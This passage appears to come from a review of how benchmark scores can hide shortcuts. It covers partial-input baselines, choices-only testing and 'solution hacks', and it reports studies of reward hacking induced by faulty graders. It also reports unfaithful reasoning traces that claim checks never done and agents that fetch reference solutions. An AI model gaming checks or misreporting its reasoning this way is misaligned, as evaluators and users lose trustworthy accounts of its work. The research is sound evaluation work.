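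$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The three terms are the text's average score across all images, the image's average score across all texts, and the overall average, which the formula subtracts because both other terms include it. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model has a smaller total squared difference from *f* across the *N*² combinations.

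Their worked example has three text-image pairs and a yes-or-no task in which a positive score means "yes". The real pairs are on the diagonal.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The additive score of the first pair is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8, instead of −1.3. The other two pairs get 2.1 and 0.5. No score changes its sign, so the model would give the same three answers without any interaction. *MultiViz* (2022), which presents tools for visualizing such models, also uses the part that the projection removes:

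$$g_{12} = f - \mathbb{E}_{t}(f) - \mathbb{E}_{v}(f) + \mathbb{E}_{t,v}(f)$$

For the first pair, this interaction term is −0.5.

We can also apply the projection to the code words. Suppose a model has learned the table perfectly and always gives the right label a score of 1 and the others 0. Each label occurs once in every row and once in every column, so its row, column and overall averages are all 1/3, and its additive score is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Since every label gets the same score, accuracy drops from 100% to chance. This shows that the model depends entirely on interactions, which neither partial-input baseline could have detected. But it doesn't show whether the model is using code words or reasoning, because properly comparing a premise with a hypothesis is an interaction too.

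Hessel and Lee tested LXMERT, a model for images and text, on VQA v2, which is balanced so that the same question has different answers for different pictures. Removing the interactions between image and text lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, while always giving the most common answer scores 23.4%. They also tried seven classification tasks based on posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, which were not balanced this way. Without the interactions, the best model lost essentially nothing on six of them and 2.4 points of F1 on the seventh.

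One of the six, a Twitter sentiment task, shows why comparing different models can mislead. A classifier that can combine text and image features scored 80.9%, and the additive version of that same classifier scored 80.7%, so combining the features added only 0.2 points. Comparing the classifier with a different, purely additive model, which scored 76.1%, would make combining them look worth almost five points. Nearly all of that gap must have come from the better classifier's use of the text and the image separately.

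A projection describes one model on one dataset. Hessel and Lee stress that a high additive score does not mean that the task needs no interaction, because the models may have failed to learn the interactions that would help. The method also needs a numerical score for every possible answer and *N*² runs of the model, which is 250,000 runs for 500 items. That would take a lot of compute if the model writes a long reasoning trace each time.

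### How much two accuracies can overlap

People can misread a successful baseline in a different way, by treating the gap in scores as the share of items that needed the full input. Suppose a model gets 80% of a benchmark right with the full input and a partial-input baseline gets 55% right. Concluding that 25% of the items needed the full input assumes that the model also solved every item the baseline solved. The table shows the largest and smallest possible overlap between the items each solved, in per cent of all items.

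| | Right both ways | Right only with full input | Right only with partial input | Wrong both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap | 55 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 35 | 45 | 20 | 0 |

In general, if the full-input accuracy is *F* and the partial-input accuracy is *P*, the share *b* of items that are right only with the full input satisfies

$$\max(0,\,F-P)\;\le\; b\;\le\;\min(F,\,1-P)$$

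In the example, *b* is between 25% and 45%. Anyone with the item-level answers can calculate it exactly, so there is little reason to publish only the two accuracies.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a system, called a judge, must find the step that made an AI agent's run fail. On one benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1, which reads every step so far, found the faulty step in 82 of 163 runs. A simple word classifier that reads only the current step also found it in 82. With equal scores, the two could have succeeded on exactly the same runs or on almost entirely different ones. They shared only 36 successes, slightly fewer than the 41 expected if their successes were unrelated.

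The tie also depended on the benchmark's mix of failures. The classifier beat GPT-4.1 by 65.7% to 48.1% on the 108 runs with deliberately injected errors, but GPT-4.1 won by 54.5% to 20.0% on the 55 natural failures. With a larger share of natural failures, GPT-4.1, which reads the whole run, would have scored higher overall.

Even with an exact count, we would not know how the model reached its answers. In the invented example, the baseline and the full-input model are both right on 35% to 55% of the items. On those items, the full-input model may have used the same clue as the baseline or worked the answer out properly. On the items that only the full-input model solved, it may have reasoned or used a clue that spans both parts of the input, like the code words.

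### Whether a full-input model uses the clue

To find out what the model does with a clue, researchers have to change the input. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote SNLI premises so that the correct labels changed, RoBERTa got 73% of the items right on average. On ordinary items, it had scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences, so without this test a critic could have attributed most of its success to artifacts.

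To check whether the rewritten premises contained new giveaway words, Srikanth and Rudinger tried a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. It scored just 16%. They also repeated the experiment on a task in which an extra sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. After they rewrote the context to reverse the right answer, RoBERTa was correct on about 75% of 300 items, where guessing gives 50%.

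Srikanth and Rudinger describe these accuracies as consistently above 70%, but accuracy was only 42% on items that changed from neutral to entailment. And 73% is still 18 points below RoBERTa's usual score. Some of the loss may come from the old clues and some from the unfamiliar rewritten items. In their more careful conclusion, Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

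Rewriting premises by hand limited earlier work to a few hundred items and one kind of model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* automates the process by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen item. Two unrelated sentences should normally get the label neutral. The researchers select the items that a model originally labelled entailment or contradiction, swap the premises, and measure the share of answers that change, which they call *attentiveness*. A model that ignores the premise scores 0%.

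A strong partial-input baseline doesn't reliably predict that models trained on the full input will ignore part of it. On three reading comprehension datasets, partial-input baselines beat the majority-class score by 32 to 71 points, so models could have scored well without the passage. Yet models trained on the full input changed more than 95% of their answers when the researchers swapped the passage. The prediction does seem to hold in NLI. On MultiNLI, where hypothesis-only baselines do well, 12 fine-tuned models scored between 46.9% and 81.8%, while on RTE, where the hypothesis contains weaker clues, the scores were 97% to 100%.

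Accuracy can also hide large differences in attentiveness. T5-large, a language model, had an accuracy of 89.3% on MultiNLI and an attentiveness of 71.5%. Adding items with swapped premises to its training data raised its attentiveness to 99.7% and left its accuracy at 89.3%. GPT-3 learned the task from examples in its prompt. Its accuracy rose with more examples, but its attentiveness on MultiNLI fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three of each label. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had memorized benchmark items, which would not help it with new combinations. All these models are several years old, so the figures don't describe current models.

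A model can also score high on attentiveness while relying on a shortcut. A random premise usually has few words in common with the hypothesis, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap would change its answer and pass, although it would fail on HANS. The extra training may have taught T5-large little more than to label unrelated sentences neutral. The test also works only if the swap changes the correct label. The researchers dropped SNLI because neutral was correct for only 70% of a sample of 50 swapped pairs. Many SNLI captions mention "a man" or "a woman", and readers assume that both sentences are about the same person.

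### Moving the clue and leaving the error in place

Xu and Gao tested judges with smaller changes that don't change the right answer. One of their benchmarks, Who&When Pro, includes 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps. The benchmark's makers created each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt that made it commit an error at one step, then resuming the run. By accident, the resumed steps contain no reasoning text, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Position rules like those Naagarajan and Streif used would have missed this shortcut, since always choosing the final step or the one before it works in only two runs.

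Because this clue is almost always right, the benchmark has hardly any natural conflict items. Xu and Gao made their own by filling the empty reasoning fields after the error, which moves the clue to step 30 and leaves the error where it was. They then measured how often a judge's answer moves along with the clue. If *X* is a run, *f*(*X*) the judge's answer, *c*(*X*) the step that the clue points to and *τ*(*X*) the altered run, this *cue-following rate* is

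$$\mathcal{F} = \Pr\big[\,f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X)) \;\big|\; f(X) = c(X),\; c(\tau(X)) \neq c(X)\,\big]$$

The condition limits the count to runs where the judge originally chose the step the clue pointed to and where the alteration moved the clue. A judge that follows the clue has a rate near 1.

They first filled the empty fields with a generic sentence about the run continuing. Only one of the 536 correct answers that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 had given at the clue's original position moved to step 30. For a stronger version, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote text about the task itself, giving a plausible purpose for each action. With this text, none of the 361 correct answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved to step 30.

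Xu and Gao also fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels, twice each, and tested them on tasks outside their training data. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the original runs and how much it dropped when the later steps contained task-related reasoning. The table also includes a classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot detect where the reasoning stops.

| Judge | Accuracy on original runs (%) | Points lost |
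|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 9.0 |
| Classifier that scores single steps | 100 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100 | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100 | 97.7 and 99.0 |

On a leaderboard, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but its skill almost disappeared when the clue moved. The added text itself can explain little of this drop, since it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before the fine-tuning, and even Claude Sonnet 5 and the classifier lost only 9.

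Surprisingly, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers followed the clue to its new position at step 30. The answers that became wrong all landed after the error, mostly towards the end of the run. A judge can depend on a clue without following it when it moves, so the loss of accuracy matters as much as the direction of the errors. The clue-following rate alone would have made it look as if these judges did not use the clue.

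The judges without fine-tuning pass both checks, which is good evidence that they don't rely on where the reasoning stops. They do need the reasoning text, since their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points without it. However, the checks cover only one clue in one set of runs, and Xu and Gao did not run the cue-following test on any other benchmark.

The single-step classifier's perfect score is harder to interpret. It proves, as Xu and Gao say, that a high score does not require comparing steps, but not that the classifier relied on an artifact. In one run, the agent reasons at the faulty step that a CD is functionally the same as a cellphone and can replace it. A careful reader could recognize this mistake without seeing any other step. Other faulty steps may contain traces of how the benchmark's makers injected the error, and the tests do not distinguish between the two possibilities. A baseline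 can therefore do well without any artifact if the part it sees is enough to solve the problem in a reasonable way.

### What reasoning models do without the question

Multiple-choice questions raise the same issue, because a model that sees only the options may be using knowledge the test is meant to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Nishant Balepur, Atrey Desai and Rachel Rudinger tested this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without a reasoning trace.

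All 12 models scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 0.557 on ARC, where chance is 0.25. If it had known the answer to some items and guessed on the rest, it would have known about 41% of the items. Adding an "I don't know" option usually lowered the models' scores by a few points at most, so their scores did not come just from being forced to guess.

Writing out their reasoning helped models less when they saw only the answer choices than when they also saw the question. It significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with choices only, and in 25 with full questions (27 by another count in the paper). GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy on ARC rose from 46.4% to 52.9%, while Command R's fell from 45.3% to 44.4%. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its traces much longer but improved its choices-only scores only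 slightly.

To learn how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 traces from ARC, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B. The sample included right and wrong answers. The researcher identified five strategies, several of which could occur in one trace:

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts about an option | "Need energy to survive" is true of all living things |
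| Eliminating inaccurate options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing properties of the options | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the missing question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number on the list |

A second researcher labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed on 93% of the labels. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger consider only the use of shallow cues clearly problematic, because the other strategies require skills that are either normally measured by multiple-choice tests or more demanding. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were significantly less likely to end in the right answer. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

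They also compared each question that a model inferred with the real one. The two had the same meaning in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures on ARC, and in 77% and 13% on MMLU. None of the inferred questions matched the original word for word, but the researchers cannot rule out that the models had seen the items in training.

We would expect a large difference even if the models chose an option first and then made up a question to fit it. A question made up for the correct option has a fair chance of matching the original, while one made up for a wrong option will hardly ever match, because the original has a different answer. The figures show that models can often reconstruct the question, but not that they did so before choosing an option or that doing so led them to the right answer.

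It can also be hard to assign a trace to one strategy. In one item, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model looked for the odd one out and considered aluminium, the only metal, and trees, the only renewable resource. It chose trees because renewable resources are more likely to come up in a school test. The trace combines knowledge of resources with an odd-one-out search and a guess about what examiners like to ask.

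All of this assumes that the traces reflect how the models chose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked this in three ways. The models mostly kept their answers when they wrote a trace, and GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace over 90% of the time. The researchers also altered 42 questions, for instance by listing the correct option twice, and the alteration always either changed a model's answer or came up in its trace. A model could pass all three checks and still justify its choice after the fact, and an obvious duplicate is easier to mention than a vague preference for a certain style of answer. The researchers reasonably call the traces "soft evidence".

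### Whether success without the question is a flaw

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that choices-only success is not always a flaw in the model or the dataset. They oppose what they describe as the conventional view, that models succeed this way by using shallow cues, which they also exploit when they see the whole question. They compare the models to students with partial knowledge, who also eliminate false options and guess sensibly. The model's reason for choosing "trees", for example, required some knowledge of energy or resources.

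This is a good defence of the models but a weaker one of the items, which are supposed to measure whether a system can answer a particular question. If a model can find the answer without the question, its success on that item doesn't show that it understood the question. The right answer might depend on a "not", a number or an unusual condition, and the model could miss it and still get the item right. Skill at guessing what examiners ask also raises the score, so two models with the same knowledge of science could get different results.

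How much it matters that models can infer questions from the answer options depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. A test of general science knowledge becomes somewhat less precise, but it still measures knowledge. A test of calculation or of reading a passage loses much more, because the model can skip the calculation or the reading. Some of the models' success may not involve inferring questions at all, as the classifiers that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone suggest.

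Comparing scores with and without the question helps, but again the scores don't show how much the two sets of solved items overlap. On SuperGPQA, a few models that answered without a reasoning trace scored about the same in both settings. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger suspect that these models used choices-only shortcuts even when they had the question. That is possible, but the models could also have solved different items in each setting. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the gap widened noticeably, so the question must have helped them on at least some items.

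Traces can also help benchmark designers decide which items to repair. One ARC question is about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. The change removed the shortcut without making the item harder for someone who can read the question, though this is only one item and another model might find a different clue in the new options.

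## Shortcuts inside the worked solution

Removing the answer options removes the clues in them, but on hard free-response problems a model can still take a shortcut in its working, for example by trying numbers until one fits. A correct answer to an ordinary mathematics problem does not show which method the model used, unlike a pass on Zhong and colleagues' impossible programming tasks, which always means the model took a shortcut.

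### One answer, three routes

Suppose a shop sells screws only in boxes of 7 and boxes of 11, and the problem is to find the largest number of screws that a customer cannot buy exactly. The answer is 59.

One can derive it from the boxes of 11. Zero to six of them hold 0, 11, 22, 33, 44, 55 or 66 screws. These totals leave seven different remainders when divided by 7, so any number of screws has the same remainder as exactly one of them. If the number is at least as large as that total, boxes of 7 can make up the difference. If it is smaller, no combination works. The largest total is 66, so the largest impossible number is 66 − 7 = 59.

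A model could instead check every number from 1 to 100 and answer 59 because it is the last one that fails, without ruling out failures above 100. Or it could use the memorized formula *ab* − *a* − *b*, which holds for two box sizes *a* and *b* with no common factor and here gives 77 − 18 = 59. A grader that checks only the final number gives all three solutions full marks.

A strategy baseline is little help here. A programmer could write the search for this problem in a few lines, but the next problem might need a search through chemical compounds. Turning an unfamiliar problem into the right search, or recalling the right formula, takes a good understanding of the problem. A system that could do this for a whole benchmark would be a strong model, not a simple baseline. Researchers therefore have to examine the solutions.

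### When a shortcut is invalid

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to do this systematically in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They call a correct solution a "solution hack" if, at an essential step, it replaces the tested ability with a strategy that experts would not accept for that problem. They ask three questions. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test? Does it bypass the tested ability, or only exercise it in an unusual way? And does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

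Two of their chemistry examples show the difference. Asked to identify a thallium salt, one model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it has the stated metal content of 81%. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. In the other example, the model derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked all the conditions and used the equation to rule out the alternatives, which showed that its answer had to be right.

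Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that the definition depends on the role of a step, so the same enumeration can be legitimate in one problem and a hack in another. The search for the screws becomes a proof if it also notes that all seven numbers from 60 to 66 are possible and that adding boxes of 7 to them reaches every larger number. Whether this improved search should count depends on whether the problem is meant to test finding the answer or reasoning about remainders.

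One of Ren and colleagues' examples is open to the same dispute. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues object that this verifies only that the candidate matches. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves that there is no other answer. Ren and colleagues can still object that the search replaces a number-theoretic derivation, but someone who thinks the sixth root is the intended insight would give the solution full marks.

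On questions that test knowledge, recalling the answer is the intended solution. Before Ren and colleagues adjusted their automatic audit, it flagged 75.5% of the answers to such questions. They advise against using the audit on recall-based subjects and recommend auditing mixed benchmarks one subject at a time.

### The expert labels and the judge models

To measure how common invalid shortcuts are, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The solutions came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts did not know which solutions an earlier automatic audit had flagged. They found invalid shortcuts in 35% of the solutions, but this is not an estimate of how often the models take them, because the researchers deliberately included many flagged solutions. Only one expert labelled each solution, so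 we don't know how often two experts would agree.

The researchers then used the same three models as a panel of judges. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and the majority decided. No model judged its own solutions, so when one of the three had written the solution, the other two both had to find a shortcut for the panel to flag it.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 65%. It caught 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But that depends on how common shortcuts are. If a share *h* of the solutions contains one, a panel with these error rates flags

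$$0.61\,h + 0.17\,(1-h),$$

which is more than *h* whenever *h* is below about 30%. The error rates also can't be the same everywhere, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems.

A separate estimate better supports their conclusion. The experts had checked both flagged and unflagged solutions from the earlier audit. When the researchers weighted these results by how common each group was in the full collection, the estimated shortcut rate for the three models rose from about 31% to 37% in mathematics and from 13% to 22% in physics. The true rates may well be higher than the panel's, but calling every panel rate a lower bound goes too far.

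### How often the panel found shortcuts

The main collection has 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The table shows the percentage that the panel flagged, and the last column covers only the strongest current version from each model family. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields.

| Problems | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All subjects | Strongest versions |
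|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Olympiad-level | 38.3 | 15.9 | 32.5 | 28.3 | 16.1 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 41.3 | 26.9 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 26.3 |

These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a solution hack requires a correct answer. They measure how often models try shortcuts. To measure the effect on benchmark scores, we need the share of correct answers that the panel flagged. That share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

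Leaving out these answers would change the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, but only 38.0% of its solutions were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts. Kimi K3 would drop from 46.9% to 41.7% and Gemini from 44.0% to 40.4%, putting both ahead of GPT-5.5. However, the comparison with Gemini is uneven because Gemini is on the panel and doesn't vote on its own solutions. Flagging one of them takes two votes out of two, while flagging one of GPT-5.5's takes two out of three.

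Shortcut rates depend on more than difficulty. PHYBench, one of the hardest benchmarks in the collection, had the lowest rate, 16%. Ren and colleagues suggest that its answers, which are formulas, are harder to search for and check than whole numbers. Even in mathematics, numerical search, enumeration and extrapolating from a few cases together made up only about a quarter of the flagged solutions. The most common shortcut was guessing a formula in mathematics and physics, and guessing the answer in chemistry. These categories are rough, since an earlier version of the audit produced shortcut labels that matched the experts' labels only weakly.

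Newer models mostly took fewer shortcuts. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions within three families, using one outside judge for each family. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

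If a model takes shortcuts only because they are convenient, it should be able to derive the answer when told to. Ren and colleagues tested this with the three panel models, using 1,008 solutions per instruction. Each of the four special instructions also allowed a model to decline if it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table gives percentages of all solutions.

| Instruction | Correct | Flagged as shortcut | Correct and not flagged | Declined |
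|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Prove that the answer is necessary | 37.6 | 9.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Derive it, or search exhaustively where that is intended | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Name a method first, then mark guessed steps | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

The share of correct, unflagged solutions barely rose under any instruction. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. This is plausible for the hardest problems. On Olympiad-level mathematics, however, the share rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the models were told to prove that the answer is necessary, so in some cases a model had taken a shortcut even though it could have derived the answer.

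The strictest instruction also lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 3.4 came from the loss of solutions that were correct and unflagged. Fewer flags don't necessarily mean fewer shortcuts, because a model could avoid a flag by making a guess look more like a derivation. The researchers based the instructions and the judges on the same expert labels, so the instructions also indicated what the judges would object to.

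### Early commitment to an answer

A judge that reads the solution can miss a shortcut that the text doesn't mention. Another approach is to interrupt the model and see how soon it settles on an answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, induced shortcuts in three small models, with three to four billion parameters, in three ways:

- They put a hint in the prompt: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by the correct answer.
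- They trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems with a hidden clue. In mathematics, the number of each question was its answer.
- They trained it with a faulty reward. In mathematics, the grader accepted any answer that was either correct or divisible by 5.

In one case, a model trained with the faulty reward had to find the constant term of an algebraic expression. It correctly worked out the two contributions, 1 and 15, then answered 15 instead of 16.

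The researchers labeled the traces by removing the source of the shortcut. With hints and clues, a trace counts as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the help but not without it. With the faulty reward, it counts if the answer passes the faulty grader but fails the proper one. These tests are a better basis for labeling than a reader's impression, but a trace would be mislabeled if the model made a chance error without the help, or if it used the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway.

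To measure commitment, they cut off the trace after each step *k* and forced the model to begin its answer. Let *p_k*(*i*) be the probability that it then gives to each possible next token *i*. Its confidence is the negative entropy of this distribution:

$$C_k = \sum_i p_k(i)\,\log p_k(i)$$

If the model assigns all ten digits equal probability, *C_k* is about −2.3. If it gives one digit a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the others, *C_k* is about −0.5. The detector computes the area under the curve of *C_k* over the whole trace, so a model that is confident from the start gets a high score. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer.

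In mathematics, a random shortcut trace scored higher than a random non-shortcut trace 78% to 83% of the time with the professor's hint, 86% to 94% with the hidden clue, and 90% to 95% with the faulty reward. In code reasoning, the range was 64% to 77%. TRACE, an older method that samples several answers at each cut and runs them through the grader, did slightly better on the hidden clue in mathematics but took more than ten times as long. GPT-4o, which judged the text of the responses, did worse, but its instructions did not include the original question or the hint. Detection was harder earlier in training, before the models relied fully on the shortcut.

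Problem difficulty could distort such comparisons, since a model may settle on an answer early just because the question is easy. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by giving a small model the same 50 school mathematics problems with and without the answer as a hint. They measured how much of the trace the model needed before at least four out of five forced answers matched its eventual answer. The median was 73% without the hint and 3% with it. The difference was even clearer on the 40 problems the model solved both times, so the measure does not just detect wrong answers.

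But the hint was still in the prompt when the researchers forced an early answer, so the model could have copied it then and still have worked through the problem when allowed to continue. The early answer shows that the model had an answer available, but it doesn't show that the rest of the trace played no part in reaching the final answer.

It can also occur without a planted shortcut. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of two large reasoning models from their internal activity long before the answers were evident from the traces, especially on easy recall questions. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not find this in a model with seven billion parameters, but one of its controls failed and its method differed somewhat. Early commitment on a recall question may be what we should expect from a competent model.

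The method would probably also miss many of the shortcuts that concern Ren and colleagues. A model that has memorized the formula for the screws could settle on 59 immediately. But one that checks the numbers one by one doesn't reach the answer until its search is nearly over, so its confidence might rise as late as that of a model that derives the answer.

### When the written reasoning misleads

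Both the experts and the judge models assume that a written solution shows how the model reached its answer. This is uncertain, as it is for the traces of models that see only the answer options. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, since the two are in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, now arguing that the comparison is meaningless for places so far apart. Each argument looks plausible, but the contradiction suggests that something else led to the "no". Such contradictions affected 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.14% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

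The researchers also looked for hidden shortcuts in correct solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. One problem is to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the solution contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step clearly invalid.

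These leaps tended to recur, which suggests they weren't just careless slips. When the researchers generated new solutions to the problems where they had confirmed a leap, 65% contained one, compared with 19% overall. Memorized answers can't explain all the leaps either, since some occurred on problems published after the models were trained. Models that reason at length before answering made fewer of them. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying it. A gap is a reason for doubt, but the model could have written a flawless derivation to fit an answer it already had.

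### How far to trust the judges

Judge models also differ in strictness. On the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46%, while Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%. Judges can also accept false claims of rigour. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The automatic audit accepted this, but an expert factored the number as 23² × 1867. Naboulsi considers Ren and colleagues' expert validation stronger than his own, but notes that they did not test whether the judges' verdicts change over time.

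*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models find errors in solutions to physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. When the final answer was correct, the models could barely tell flawed solutions from sound ones. Averaging the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed gives 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving them the correct answer hardly helped. When the researchers presented a solution's wrong answer as the known correct one, the models flagged 39 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had no reference answer. Ren and colleagues avoid this particular problem by withholding the reference answer from their judges.

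Yeadon and colleagues also found far fewer serious failures. Of 154 correct solutions by three leading models, 24 contained an error, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. In the other 22, the model corrected the error or the error did not affect the answer. The two findings are compatible because Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error merely for lacking a proof. A correctly remembered formula would pass their check, but using one in place of a derivation is the most common physics shortcut on Ren and colleagues' list.

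Checking each step for errors can't replace judging the method. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on correct solutions, it found no errors in 15% of those that used shortcuts and flagged minor errors in 53% of those that didn't.

### Harder searches and required proofs

Benchmark designers can make a shortcut impractical by changing the problem, but they have to know which shortcut to block. If the boxes held 20-digit numbers of screws, listing the possibilities would be impractical, but the remembered formula would still work. If there were a third box size, the formula would no longer work, since no comparably simple one exists for three sizes, but a search would still succeed with small numbers. Ren and colleagues mention several benchmarks that take such precautions, including FrontierMath, which uses answers that are hard to guess, and MATH-Perturb, which changes problems so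 that brute force fails.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that benchmarks graded only on final answers test question answering and not inference, and tests models on proofs instead. Some graders already penalize how a model got its answer. According to Naboulsi, the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, a ranking of programming agents, has since August 2026 given attempts on one benchmark a zero if it flags them as cheating, for example for fetching a reference solution from the web.

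Requiring a proof deals well with incomplete searches and unsupported guesses. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it, so no judge has to decide whether an argument is rigorous. But the program accepts any valid proof, even one that doesn't use the ability the designer hoped to test. For the six primes, it would be enough to verify that the numbers are consecutive primes and multiply them, so a model that found them by searching would still get full marks.
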